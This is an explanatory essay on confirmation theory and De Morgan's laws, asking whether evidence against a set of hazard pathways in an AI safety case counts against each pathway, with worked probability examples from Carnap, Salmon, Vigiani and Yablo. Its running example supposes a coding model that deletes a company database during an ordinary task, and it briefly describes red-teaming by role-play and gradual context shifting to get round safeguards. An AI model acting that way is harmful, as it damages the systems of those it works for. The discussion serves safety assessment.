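# Does evidence against a set of hazard pathways rule out each pathway?

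## What does it mean to have evidence about several hazard pathways at once?

Most complex systems can cause harm in more than one way. People who assess such a system have to decide what their evidence shows about the dangers as a group and what it shows about each one. How evidence for a compound claim relates to evidence for its parts is an old subject in logic and in confirmation theory, the branch of the philosophy of science that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. It has recently become a practical question too, because developers of advanced AI systems have begun to write structured arguments that their systems are safe, and these arguments usually cover several dangers together.

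A company that deploys an AI model to write code might identify two ways the deployment could do harm. On pathway A, the model gives outsiders usable help with an attack, such as working code that exploits a software flaw. On pathway B, the model's own actions damage the company's systems, as when it deletes a database while carrying out an ordinary request. Only pathway A needs an outsider with bad intentions. A measure against one pathway may do nothing about the other. For example, a filter that blocks requests for attack code will not stop the model from carelessly deleting a database.

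A *hazard pathway* is a route by which a system could come to cause a specified harm, and a pathway is *open* if the harm could occur that way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses an international standard's definitions of three related terms from safety engineering: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Openness is cruder than risk because it has no degrees. Pathway B can be open even if the model is unlikely to break anything or the damage would be small.

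### The four states

With two pathways there are four possible states, exactly one of which is actual. Let "A" also stand for the claim that pathway A is open, and "B" for the claim that pathway B is open.

| State | A | B | A or B | A and B | Neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither open | false | false | false | false | true |
| A only | true | false | true | false | false |
| B only | false | true | true | false | false |
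| Both open | true | true | true | true | false |

Every claim about the pathways corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. A is true in "A only" and "both open", and B is true in "B only" and "both open". The *negation* of a claim is true in all the remaining states, so "not A" is true in "neither open" and "B only". A *disjunction*, "A or B", is true wherever at least one of its two claims (its *disjuncts*) is true, which is every state except "neither open". A *conjunction*, "A and B", is true only where both claims are true, which is "both open".

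The "or" in this table is inclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) gives the classical rule that a disjunction is true if at least one disjunct is true, so it remains true when both are. This is the right reading for hazards because if "A or B" meant that exactly one pathway is open, its denial would be true both when neither is open and when both are. A company that had established the denial might then be in the best state or the worst.

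On the inclusive reading the denial of "A or B" is true in one state only, "neither open". The same state results from denying the disjuncts separately and joining the denials: "not A" picks out "neither open" and "B only", "not B" picks out "neither open" and "A only", and the one state they share is "neither open". Hence

not (A or B) is equivalent to (not A) and (not B).

This is one of the two De Morgan laws, and it means that "neither pathway is open" is both the denial of a disjunction and a conjunction of two denials. The other law states that "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". This is a much weaker claim because it holds in three of the four states, including the two in which only one pathway is open. An assessor who has shown only that the pathways are not both open has therefore not ruled out either one.

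The law for "not (A or B)" holds in full in intuitionistic logic, a stricter system in which asserting a claim requires a proof of it. Only half of the law for "not (A and B)" holds there, because one can refute the conjunction without having a refutation of either part. The law for "not (A or B)", which matters most for hazard pathways, therefore does not depend on the more contested principles of classical logic.

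### Safety cases and evaluations

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, described them as an aspiration and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

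The example includes the words "for a stated use" because whether pathway B is open depends on what the company allows the model to access. Changing those permissions could move the deployment from "neither open" to "B only" even if the model stays the same.

Much of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from *evaluations*, tests of what a system can do or tends to do. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes two common kinds. In one, evaluators ask the model for dangerous or abusive material and check whether it refuses. In the other, called red-teaming, researchers try to get round the model's safeguards, for example by role-play or repeated questioning. Both kinds provide evidence about pathway A. To learn about pathway B, the company would have to watch what the model does when it has tools and a task.

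A *clean result* is an evaluation outcome in which the evaluators observed no sign of the hazard. The strength of this evidence depends on *coverage*, which is the probability, for each pathway, that the evaluations would reveal it if it were open. A test programme can therefore have high coverage of A and zero coverage of B. Coverage can also be low for a pathway that the evaluators tried to test. Kumari reports Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model may answer properly at first and give harmful information later, after the user has gradually shifted the context. A single-prompt evaluation would then have lower coverage of pathway A than you would expect from the number of prompts.

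### Three senses of support

*Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures (2013)* models a piece of evidence as a subset of the possible states, namely those that remain possible if the evidence is right. The actual state may lie outside the subset, since sources can mislead, and different sources may disagree. In this model, a person can have evidence for one claim and evidence for another without having evidence that both are true. So if one team reports on pathway A and another on pathway B, their reports may not provide evidence for the two findings together.

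Evidence *settles* a claim if the claim is true in every state that the evidence leaves possible. Suppose damage would require write access to a company system, and a record of permissions shows that the model has no such access. The record eliminates "B only" and "both open". Pathway B is closed in the two remaining states, so the record settles "not B". It doesn't settle whether A is open, because A is open in one of those states and closed in the other. The conclusion about B depends on the assumption that damage requires write access. If the model could do damage by another route, the same record would no longer settle "not B".

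Few evaluations settle a claim, and the other senses of support use probability. Evidence *makes a claim probable* if the claim's probability, given the evidence, reaches a stated threshold. For example, a long record of similar deployments without damage might make "not B" probable at a threshold of 95 percent. Evidence *raises the probability* of a claim if the claim is more probable given the evidence than before it. One suspicious output raises the probability of A, even if A remains unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the first notion firmness and the second relevance. It sets the basic threshold for firmness at one half but notes that some authors put it higher. Entailment, which corresponds to settling a claim, is the limiting case of both notions and the strongest support a given claim can receive.

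Evidence can meet one of the two probabilistic senses without meeting the other, as invented figures for the coding model show. Of 1,000 deployments like the company's, 900 are in the state "neither open", 60 in "A only", 30 in "B only" and 10 in "both open". Pathway A is therefore open in 70 of them, or 7 percent. A red team tries to extract help with an attack. Where A is open, the team reports success half the time, so the coverage of A is 50 percent. Where A is closed, the team mistakes useless output for usable help in one case out of ten. It therefore reports success in 35 deployments where A is open and in 93 where it is closed.

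A reported success therefore raises the probability of A from 7 percent to 35 in 128, or about 27 percent, which is still below a threshold of one half. The probability of "not A" falls from 93 percent to 73 percent, so "not A" remains more likely than not despite the evidence against it. The statistician I. J. Good thought it wrong to say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it leaves the hypothesis close to certain but less certain than before. His view is one reason some philosophers have abandoned the firmness notion of confirmation. But a safety decision can hardly do without that notion, because the company needs to know how probable the harm is now, as well as whether the last test raised or lowered that probability.

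The red team reports nothing in the other 872 deployments, and A is open in 35 of these, about 4 percent. A clean result therefore raises the probability of "not A" to 96 percent. If the company's threshold is one half, "not A" is above it whatever the red team finds, so the evaluation could not have changed the verdict. If the threshold is 95 percent, "not A" is below it before the test, above it after a clean result, and well below it after a reported success.

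If evidence supports a claim by raising its probability, the two outcomes of a test can't both support the same claim. If a reported success lowers the probability of "not A", the absence of one must raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a father's guilt, and who would have taken the child's failure to report abuse as confirming it too. Anyone who objects to that reasoning is probably relying on this relevance notion of support, because under the firmness notion, both outcomes can leave guilt probable. The same objection applies to a developer who would cite any evaluation result as a reason to think the model safe.

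Evidence can make several rival explanations more probable without making each of them more probable than not. Suppose an infection of unknown origin does not respond to antibiotics. This makes a bacterial cause less probable and can make several viral diagnoses more probable, although at most one of them is correct. It cannot raise two incompatible diagnoses above 50% each, because their probabilities would then add up to more than one.

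The senses of support also differ in what follows from a supported claim. In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Gustav Hempel proposed that, on any theory of confirmation, evidence that supports a claim should also support whatever the claim logically entails. Not every sense of support meets this requirement. This matters for hazard pathways because "neither pathway is open" entails "A is not open". So whether evidence against a set of pathways rules out each pathway depends on whether "evidence against" means evidence that establishes that no pathway in the set is open, makes this probable or raises its probability.

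### Two questions

Suppose the company's systems go down, and investigators trace the failure to code that the model wrote. They cannot yet tell whether an outsider used the model's help to attack the company (pathway A) or the model broke something in the course of its own work (pathway B). They have evidence that A or B is open, but do they also have evidence that A is open, or evidence that B is? Evidence is *prime* if, whenever it supports "A or B", it supports A or supports B. Otherwise it is *non-prime*. *A Hyperintensional Logic of Non-prime Evidence* (Vigiani 2024) gives the everyday example of a failed login, which is evidence that the email address or the password is wrong.

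The other question concerns evidence *against* a disjunction. Suppose that nothing has gone wrong, and the company's evaluations support the claim that neither pathway is open. Do they also support the claim that A is not open, and the claim that B is not open? By De Morgan's law, this question is about whether evidence for a conjunction supports each of its parts. We can't get the answer by taking the answer to the investigators' question and negating each claim, because negating a disjunction turns the "or" into an "and". The company needs an answer for each pathway because the staff who screen outsiders' requests and the staff who set the model's permissions make different decisions.

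## Why can evidence support "A or B" without supporting A or supporting B?

In Vigiani's login example, the site's refusal to log the user in is evidence that the email address or password is wrong, but it is not evidence that the address is wrong, nor is it evidence that the password is wrong.

Let A be "the address is wrong" and B be "the password is wrong". As with two hazard pathways, there are four possible states: neither is wrong, only the address is, only the password is, or both are. If the site checks logins correctly, the refusal eliminates the state in which neither is wrong. "A or B" is true in all three remaining states, so the refusal proves it. But A is false if only the password is wrong, and B is false if only the address is wrong, so the refusal proves neither. If the user then finds that the address was right, the only remaining state is the one in which only the password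 is wrong, so B is true.

### Prime theories

Logicians describe this situation using *theories*, which are sets of claims that contain everything that follows from their members. A theory is *prime* if, whenever it contains "A or B", it also contains A or contains B. The claims that follow from "the address is wrong or the password is wrong" form a theory that isn't prime, because it contains that claim but neither of its two parts.

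Disjunctions carry more information in constructive logic. On the standard informal reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disjunction, a proof of "A or B" consists of a proof of A or a proof of B. Intuitionistic logic therefore has the *disjunction property*, meaning that if it proves a disjunction, it proves at least one of the disjuncts. Classical logic lacks this property because it proves "p or not p" for every claim p, even when it proves neither p nor "not p". It has only a weaker version, which covers disjunctions whose two sides share no basic claims.

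All evidence would be prime if it were all constructive proof, but a refused login is not a constructive proof that the address or the password is wrong. It shows that they are not both right. Inferring from this that one or the other is not right requires the half of De Morgan's law that intuitionistic logic lacks. An intuitionist could make that inference here only with a method for checking at least one of the entries separately.

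The disjunction property also concerns only what a logic proves without premises. An administrator who knows which entry is wrong might tell the user only that one of them is. The user can then add "A or B" as a premise, and the resulting theory is non-prime even in intuitionistic logic. *Polytopological Semantics for Intuitionistic Modal Logics* (2026) uses a standard method for extending such a theory to a prime one. The method goes through all the formulas of the language in turn and adds each one it consistently can, and whenever it adds a disjunction it also adds one of the disjuncts. It could extend the user's theory to contain A or to contain B, and the administrator gave no reason to prefer either extension.

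A classical theory that leaves any claim p undecided contains "p or not p" without containing either side. A consistent classical theory is therefore prime only if it decides every claim in its language, so almost all evidence is non-prime. For example, proof that the address is wrong leaves open whether the password is wrong, so it supports "the password is wrong or it isn't" without supporting either disjunct. For hazard pathways, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether evidence that supports "A or B" for these two pathways also supports A or supports B.

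### Vigiani's logic of evidence

The logic in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* already allows non-prime evidence. It represents pieces of evidence as sets of possible worlds, and a person has evidence for a claim if the claim is true in every world in at least one of these sets. Vigiani calls the collection of sets the *evidence base*, each set an *evidence set*, and each member of a set an *evidence state*.

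In that earlier logic, the evidence states are classical worlds, which are fully determinate, so if "A or B" is true in a world, then A is true in it or B is. The refused login corresponds to a set of three worlds, and neither A nor B is true in all three. The user would have evidence for A only if the evidence base also contained a smaller set with A true in every world. It need not, because an evidence base can contain a set without containing its subsets. Vigiani therefore traces the failure in the earlier logic to the evidence base.

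He thinks the refusal in the login example is a single item of information that is indeterminate by itself. His logic therefore replaces worlds with *information states*, each of which records how things are according to someone's information. An information state can be incomplete or even contradictory. He orders the states so that s ≤ t if t contains at least the information in s.

Some states are prime. A prime state that contains at least the information in s is a *prime refinement* of s, and it resolves every disjunction that s supports by supporting one of the disjuncts. Possible worlds are prime states that are also consistent and complete, and at these worlds "or" behaves classically. For information states in general, the rule is:

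s supports "A or B" if and only if every prime refinement of s supports A or supports B.

The rule allows different refinements to support different disjuncts. The information in the refused login has three refinements: only the address is wrong, only the password is wrong, or both are. Each supports A or supports B, so the original state supports "A or B". Vigiani also proves that a state supports a claim exactly when all its prime refinements do. So the original state doesn't support A, because one refinement doesn't support A, and it doesn't support B, because another doesn't support B. A prime state counts as a refinement of itself, so it can support a disjunction only by supporting a disjunct.

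A person at a given world has evidence for a claim if the set of all information states that support the claim belongs to that world's evidence base.

Vigiani's Countermodel 2 is meant to show that in this logic a person can have evidence for "p or q" without having evidence for p or evidence for q. It has three states: w, the only possible world; t, another prime state; and s, a non-prime state that t refines. The claim p holds only at t, and q holds nowhere. The evidence base at w contains the set {s}. Since t supports p, s supports "p or q", but s is supposed to support neither p nor q.

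As printed, however, the model breaks two of the paper's own conditions. A basic claim must hold at a state if it holds at all of that state's prime refinements. The only prime refinement of s is t, so p should hold at s, which would remove the counterexample. An evidence set must also include every state that contains at least as much information as one of its members, so a set that contains s must contain t. The model works if s has a second prime refinement, u, at which q holds and p doesn't. The evidence set then consists of s, t and u.

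| State | Prime? | Supports p | Supports q | Supports "p or q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (the world) | yes | no | no | no |
| s | no | no | no | yes |
| t | yes | yes | no | yes |
| u | yes | no | yes | yes |

All three states in the evidence set support "p or q", but only t supports p and only u supports q. A person at w therefore has evidence for "p or q" but not for either disjunct, as Vigiani intended. The evidence is misleading, since neither p nor q is true at w, but the logic allows misleading evidence.

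In the repaired model, the difference between the two logics looks smaller than Vigiani suggests. Without s, the evidence set would contain only t and u, and it would still support "p or q" throughout without supporting p throughout or q throughout. The indeterminate state s therefore doesn't change the verdict, but it lets the logic represent the refusal as one state of information that a person can be in. This is closer to the user's situation than a list of three complete worlds.

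The two logics differ more over trivial disjunctions. In the earlier logic, anyone who has evidence for anything also has evidence for every classical tautology, including "the password is wrong or it isn't". In Vigiani's logic, a person doesn't automatically have this kind of non-prime evidence, because information states need not support such tautologies. It also lacks a rule that turns evidence for "not both right" into evidence for "one or the other is wrong". Vigiani's reason is that rejecting a conjunction is generally weaker than rejecting one of its parts. A model of the refused login therefore has to treat "the address is wrong" and "the password is wrong" as basic claims, like p and q in the countermodel, and not as denials that the entries are right.

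Vigiani takes the non-prime states from Fine's *Models for entailment* (1974), which gave a semantics for relevant logic. In this family of logics, "if A then B" requires a real connection between A and B. In the usual semantics for these logics, a state supports "A or B" only if it supports A or supports B. Fine also allowed non-prime states, which are theories that can support "A or B" without supporting either. Vigiani added a way to talk about a person's evidence and combined it with classical worlds. *Why Entailment?* also uses a version of Fine's models, extended to statements about "all" and "some".

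A non-classical logic can still have only prime states, meaning states that support "A or B" only if they support A or support B. Sedlár (2026), in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, develops an intuitionistic logic of evidence whose states are all prime, though they may be incomplete. Pieces of evidence in that logic are sets of states, so a piece of evidence can still support "A or B" without supporting either one, when some states in the set support only A and the others support only B.

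### The probability of each disjunct

Suppose exactly one of ten pathways is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. Then it is certain that at least one is open, but each pathway has only a 0.1 probability of being open. If a claim must have a probability above 0.1 to count as probable, the evidence makes the disjunction probable without making any disjunct probable.

Evidence can support "A or B" without supporting either one alone, even when "A or B" is uncertain. In a lottery with three equally likely tickets, ticket 1 and ticket 2 each have a one-third probability of winning, but the probability that one of them wins is two thirds. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) uses a three-ticket lottery to argue that a logic for drawing plausible conclusions must not guarantee that whenever it proves a disjunction, it also proves one of the disjuncts.

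Probability does put a limit on how weak the support for the disjuncts can be. The probability of a disjunction is never more than the sum of the probabilities of its disjuncts:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

If the disjunction has probability t, then at least one of the n disjuncts has probability t/n or more. Otherwise each would be below t/n, and their sum would be below t. The ten equally likely pathways sit exactly at this limit, with t = 1 and n = 10. (Belief functions, an alternative to probability, have no such limit, because they can give a disjunction more support than its disjuncts have in total.)

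How useful the limit is depends on the threshold. If there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of two pathways is open, one of them must have at least a 47.5 percent chance of being open, but that minimum is below one half. However probable a disjunction of two or more claims is, its probability doesn't guarantee that any one of them has a probability above one half. But a company might decide that any pathway with at least a 1 percent chance of being open needs a safeguard. If there is a 10 percent chance that at least one of ten pathways is open, at least one must meet that standard, although the calculation doesn't identify which.

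Evidence can also support a claim by raising its probability, and Vigiani's description of the login seems less convincing in this sense. Suppose all four states were equally likely before the attempt. The table compares the ordinary refusal with a more informative message that exactly one of the two entries is wrong.

| What the user knows | Address wrong | Password wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
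| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| At least one entry is wrong | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Exactly one entry is wrong | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The ordinary refusal raises the probability that the address is wrong from 50 to 67 percent, and it does the same for the password. In general, learning only "A or B" divides the probabilities of A and of B by the earlier probability of "A or B". Unless "A or B" was already certain, this raises the probability of each claim that had some chance of being true. So the refusal is some evidence that the address is wrong, if "evidence" means anything that raises a claim's probability. Vigiani's description is correct if evidence has to settle a claim or bring its probability above a threshold higher than two thirds.

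The more informative message is non-prime even when support means raising probability. It rules out the state in which both entries are wrong and the state in which neither is, so the disjunction becomes certain while each disjunct stays at 50 percent.

### How the disjunction was learned

The calculation for the ordinary refusal assumed that the user learned only "A or B". But people often learn a disjunction through one of its disjuncts, and Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that this can change what they should then believe.

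His argument uses *truthmakers*, the facts that make a claim true. Fine and Jago define an exact truthmaker in *Logic for Exact Entailment* as a state that guarantees the truth of a claim and is wholly relevant to it. On Yablo's account, a fact makes "A or B" true if it makes A true or makes B true. So "Al's coin or Betty's coin landed heads" has two truthmakers, one for each coin.

Al and Betty toss their coins side by side on a stage, and an observer can't tell which coin is whose. In one version, curtains close before either coin lands, and the observer then learns from a sign that at least one landed heads. This leaves three equally likely outcomes, so each coin has a two-thirds chance of having landed heads, and there is a one-third chance that both did.

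In another version, the observer sees the left-hand coin land heads, but the curtain hides the other coin while it is still in the air. The observer again learns that Al's coin or Betty's coin landed heads, without learning which. There is an even chance that the visible coin is Al's. If it isn't, Al's coin is hidden and has an even chance of heads. The probability that Al's coin landed heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The probability is the same for Betty's coin, and the probability that both landed heads is 1/2.

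Standard Bayesian updating on "A or B" gives two thirds in both versions, because it depends only on whether the disjunction is true. Yablo proposes a rule called *active conditioning*. The observer first assigns a probability to each thing the observation may have shown. The new probability of a hypothesis is the average of its earlier probabilities conditional on each of these things, weighted by the assigned probabilities. In the second version, the observer gives equal weight to having seen Al's coin and having seen Betty's, and the rule gives three quarters.

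A Bayesian can reply that the second observer learned more than "A or B". The observer also learned that the left-hand coin landed heads, and ordinary updating on that fact gives three quarters too. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this approach, but he objects that a full description of how someone learned a claim would often be bafflingly complex, and that the learner would need to know in advance how probable each hypothesis is given that description. This objection has some force for a confused glimpse or a hazy memory, but little for the single visible coin, because the extra fact is easy to state and the calculation is short.

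Yablo also applies active conditioning to a case from the philosopher Stephan Krämer. A doctor says that an ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is logically equivalent to saying that it is sprained, so if the two injuries are independent, standard updating leaves the probability of a break unchanged, say at one half. Active conditioning raises it to three quarters if the doctor was equally likely to have established only that the ankle was sprained or that it was both sprained and broken. An obvious objection is that the doctor's choice of words is evidence too. Yablo replies that the words clearly imply only that a break is possible, which the patient already knew. But patients also know something about why doctors mention breaks, and a Bayesian could include that in the evidence.

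When someone learns "A or B" by learning that one of the two is true, the two sides agree on the main point, which is that "A or B" alone doesn't determine how probable A and B each are. Suppose hazard pathways A and B each have a 50% chance of being open, independently of each other, and each has a perfectly reliable test. The company could learn in several ways that at least one pathway is open.

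| How the company learns it | A open | B open | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester checks both and reports only that at least one is open | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| A tester checks one at random, finds it open and doesn't say which | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| A tester checks only A and finds it open | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A summary recording only "A or B is open" would be true in all three cases. In the last case, it would support A and B equally, even though the test behind it settled A. *Conditioning on Disjunctive Knowledge* (2013) raises a related problem for automated systems that reason from what is typically true. One remedy it considers is to require such a system to track whether its information establishes one of the disjuncts or only the disjunction.

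Even a report that names a pathway can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the tester chose it. If the tester checked only A and reported that it was open, the chance that B is also open would be one half. That chance would drop to one third if the tester had checked both pathways and named an open one, choosing at random if both were open.

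## Does evidence against "A or B" count against A and against B?

A refused login shows that the address or the password is wrong, but not which one. A successful login rules out "the address or the password is wrong", so it rules out each error. Evidence that makes "neither A nor B" probable, without proving it, also makes A improbable and B improbable. But evidence that only lowers the probability of "A or B" can raise the probability of A and the probability of B.

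### Evidence that settles "neither"

Both pathways are closed in only one of the four states, so evidence that rules out the other three proves both "not A" and "not B". For example, if records prove that the company never deployed the coding model, the deployment can't have helped an attacker or deleted a database.

The same step holds in Vigiani's logic, even though a state there can support "A or B" without supporting A or supporting B. The derivation below uses only his definitions but does not come from his paper. His rule for "not" relies on compatibility between prime states, where one state is compatible with another if it supports nothing that the other rejects. A state supports "not A" if and only if no state compatible with any of its prime refinements supports A.

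Suppose a state s supports "not (A or B)". Then no state compatible with a prime refinement of s supports "A or B". Any state that supports A also supports "A or B", because its refinements keep its information and so support A. Hence no state compatible with a prime refinement of s supports A, which means that s supports "not A". The same argument shows that s supports "not B". In Vigiani's logic, a person who has evidence for a claim also has evidence for anything supported by every state that supports the claim. So a person with evidence for "not (A or B)" has evidence for "not A" and evidence for "not B".

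The converse inference, from evidence against A and evidence against B to evidence against "A or B", does not always hold. A single state that supports both "not A" and "not B" also supports "not (A or B)", because only prime states count as compatible, and a prime state can't support "A or B" without supporting A or supporting B. But a person may have evidence for "not A" in one evidence set and evidence for "not B" in another, and Vigiani's logic, like the earlier one it builds on, does not automatically combine them. He is thinking of people who fail to combine two sources of information, and he mentions a theory on which people store their beliefs in separate fragments. Separate proofs that A is closed and that B is closed may therefore not amount to evidence, in his sense, that neither pathway is open.

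### Evidence that makes "neither" probable

A can't be more probable than "A or B", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The same holds for B. So if the probability that at least one pathway is open is at most e, the probability that each one is open is also at most e. For example, evidence that makes "neither pathway is open" at least 95 percent probable makes "not A" and "not B" each at least 95 percent probable. This holds for any number of pathways, however they are connected.

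An upper limit on the probability that at least one pathway is open also applies to each pathway, and it can't be divided among them. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that at least one of twenty pathways is open. One pathway might account for the whole 1 percent while the other nineteen are certainly closed. Or each might have a 1 percent chance of being open, if all twenty would be open together. This matters when some harms are worse than others. A company might accept only a 0.1 percent chance that the model gives usable help with an attack (A) but a 1 percent chance that it can delete a database (B). Showing that "A or B" has a probability of at most 1 percent would then be enough for B but not for A.

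Limits on the separate pathways give a much weaker limit on the set. The probability of "A or B" is at most the sum of the probabilities of A and B. If each of twenty pathways has a 1 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open ranges from 1 percent, if all twenty open and close together, to 20 percent, if no two can be open together. If the pathways are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2 percent. To guarantee a limit of 1 percent for the set without knowing how the pathways are connected, the company would have to show that each has a probability of at most 0.05 percent.

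The difference can matter with only two pathways. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the red team reported nothing in 872. Of these, 810 had neither pathway open, 30 had only A open, 27 had only B open, and 5 had both open. After a clean result, the probability is 96.0 percent that A is closed and 96.3 percent that B is closed, but only 92.9 percent that both are closed. At a threshold of 95 percent, the company could report that A is probably closed and that B is probably closed, but not that both probably are.

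### Evidence that lowers the probability of "A or B"

The probability of a disjunction depends on how much its disjuncts overlap. Adding the probabilities of A and B counts the state "both open" twice, so the addition rule subtracts it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

This rule holds before the evidence and after it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

change in P(A or B) = change in P(A) + change in P(B) − change in P(A and B).

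"A or B" can therefore become less probable while A and B each become more probable. This happens when the probability of "A and B" rises by more than the sum of the increases in the probabilities of A and B.

Suppose an auditor finds that the company relies on one safeguard for both pathways. A shared safeguard tends to work against both or fail against both, so the auditor would rarely find exactly one pathway open. The figures in the table are invented.

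| State or claim | Probability before | Chance of this finding | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 25% | 10% | 8.3% |
| B only | 25% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Both open | 10% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Neither open | 40% | 37.5% | 50% |
| **A** | 35% | | 41.7% |
| **B** | 35% | | 41.7% |
| **A or B** | 60% | | 50% |

The finding lowers the probability that at least one pathway is open by 10 percentage points, but raises the probability that each one is open by almost 7 points. This is possible because the probability that both are open rises by about 23 points. The identity above implies that any evidence that makes "A or B" less probable but A and B each more probable must also make "A and B" more probable.

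The auditor's finding is good news if any harm would end the project, because the chance that both pathways are closed has risen from 40 to 50 percent. But it may be bad news if the harms add up, because the expected number of open pathways, which is the sum of the two pathways' probabilities of being open, has risen from 0.70 to 0.83.

The opposite reversal is also possible. Suppose the company planned two safeguards, one for each pathway, and its accounts show that it paid for only one, without showing which. An auditor would expect to find this if exactly one pathway is open. It is less likely if neither is open, and unlikely if both are, because the safeguard the company bought would have to have failed.

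| State or claim | Probability before | Chance of this finding | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 20% | 100% | 34.5% |
| B only | 20% | 100% | 34.5% |
| Both open | 30% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Neither open | 30% | 50% | 25.9% |
| **A** | 50% | | 39.7% |
| **B** | 50% | | 39.7% |
| **A or B** | 70% | | 74.1% |

The accounts count against A and against B, but they raise the probability that at least one of the two is open from 70 to 74 percent. A reviewer who assessed each pathway separately would record two improvements and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the deployment as a whole had become safer.

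Both reversals need evidence about how the pathways are related. The shared safeguard makes it more likely that the pathways are both open or both closed, while the single payment makes it more likely that only one is open.

### Carnap's chess tournament

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described such reversals in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and Salmon brought them to a wider audience in *Confirmation and Relevance* (1975). In one of Carnap's examples, ten people play in a chess tournament, and each is equally likely to win.

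| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 3 women |

Let A be "someone from out of town wins" and B be "a senior wins". Each has a probability of 1/2, and "A or B" has a probability of 7/10, because it is false only if one of the three local juniors wins. Now suppose a woman wins. Three of the five women are seniors from out of town, and the other two are local juniors. The probabilities of A and B therefore each rise to 3/5, but the probability of "A or B" falls to 3/5.

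If a man wins instead, A and B each fall to 2/5, and "A or B" rises to 4/5. When a test result would raise a claim's probability, its absence would lower it. So if a result would make "A or B" less likely but A and B each more likely, its absence would do the opposite. If the auditor had found no shared safeguard, the probability of each pathway would have fallen from 35 to 32 percent, and the probability of "A or B" would have risen from 60 to 64 percent.

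Evidence against "A or B" can greatly raise the probability of A and of B. Salmon imagines a patient with a 50 percent chance of bacterial pneumonia, a 50 percent chance of viral pneumonia and a 2 percent chance of both, which makes the chance of having pneumonia at all 98 percent. A doctor runs a test that reliably detects the rare patients who have both forms. Anyone else who tests positive usually has neither form. The patient tests positive, which raises the probability of each form to 90 percent and lowers the probability of pneumonia to 91 percent.

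Another of Salmon's examples shows that evidence can even prove a disjunction while counting against each disjunct. Two radioactive atoms each independently eject a particle, which has a 20 percent chance of being an electron, a 10 percent chance of being a positron (an electron's positively charged counterpart), and a 70 percent chance of being an alpha particle. The particles then meet and annihilate each other, so one was an electron and the other a positron. For each atom, the probability that it ejected something other than an electron falls from 80 to 50 percent. But the probability that at least one of the atoms did so rises from 96 to 100 percent.

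This cannot happen when evidence refutes a disjunction, because the probabilities of both disjuncts then fall to zero. But evidence that refutes a conjunction can make each conjunct more probable. In another tournament that Salmon describes, learning that the winner is a man raises the probability that a local player won from 30 to 40 percent, and does the same for the probability that a junior won. It also rules out a local junior as the winner, because no local junior is a man. Salmon also tells the story of a scientist whose experiment refutes the combination of his favourite hypothesis and the assumptions he needed to test it, and who then tells his wife that he has confirmed both. Similarly, evidence proving that two pathways are not both open may raise the probability that each one is open.

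### When the reversals cannot happen

Salmon grants that he has no examples of these reversals from the history of science. But he argues that if they never occur in practice, scientists must know more about their hypotheses than that the evidence makes each of them more probable, and he tries to work out what else they know.

If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A and B" is always zero, so the change in the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the changes for A and for B. More generally, if evidence lowers the probability of "A or B" and doesn't raise the probability of "A and B", at least one of A and B must become less probable. The other may keep the same probability, as when a test bears on only one pathway, or may become more probable.

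Independence between A and B also helps, but only if they remain independent given the evidence. The two atoms emit their particles independently, but the annihilation makes one particle's identity depend entirely on the other's. So a company can't rule out a reversal just by showing that its pathways have separate causes. It would also have to show that the new evidence doesn't make them dependent on each other.

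Evidence against "A or B" always counts against both pathways if it is equally likely in each of the three states where at least one is open (only A, only B, or both). The relative probabilities of those states then stay the same, so A and B fall in proportion to "A or B". For example, if such evidence lowered "A or B" from 60 to 50 percent, it would lower a pathway that started at 35 percent to about 29 percent. The auditor's finding was ten times as likely with both pathways open as with only one open, so it did not lower A and B proportionally.

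The coding model's two pathways don't exclude each other, and they plausibly share safeguards. The reversals therefore seem harder to dismiss here than in the sciences Salmon had in mind. Still, they occur only when evidence substantially changes the relation between the pathways, and many tests won't provide such evidence.

Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, show that the circumstances need not be very special. They imagine a researcher who claims that some evidence confirms the conjunction of two hypotheses. A reviewer rejects the claim as a blunder because everyone in the field knows that the evidence disconfirms each hypothesis, but the researcher could still be right. If the hypotheses are "A is not open" and "B is not open", their conjunction is "neither pathway is open", and the researcher's claim has the same form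 as the shared safeguard example.

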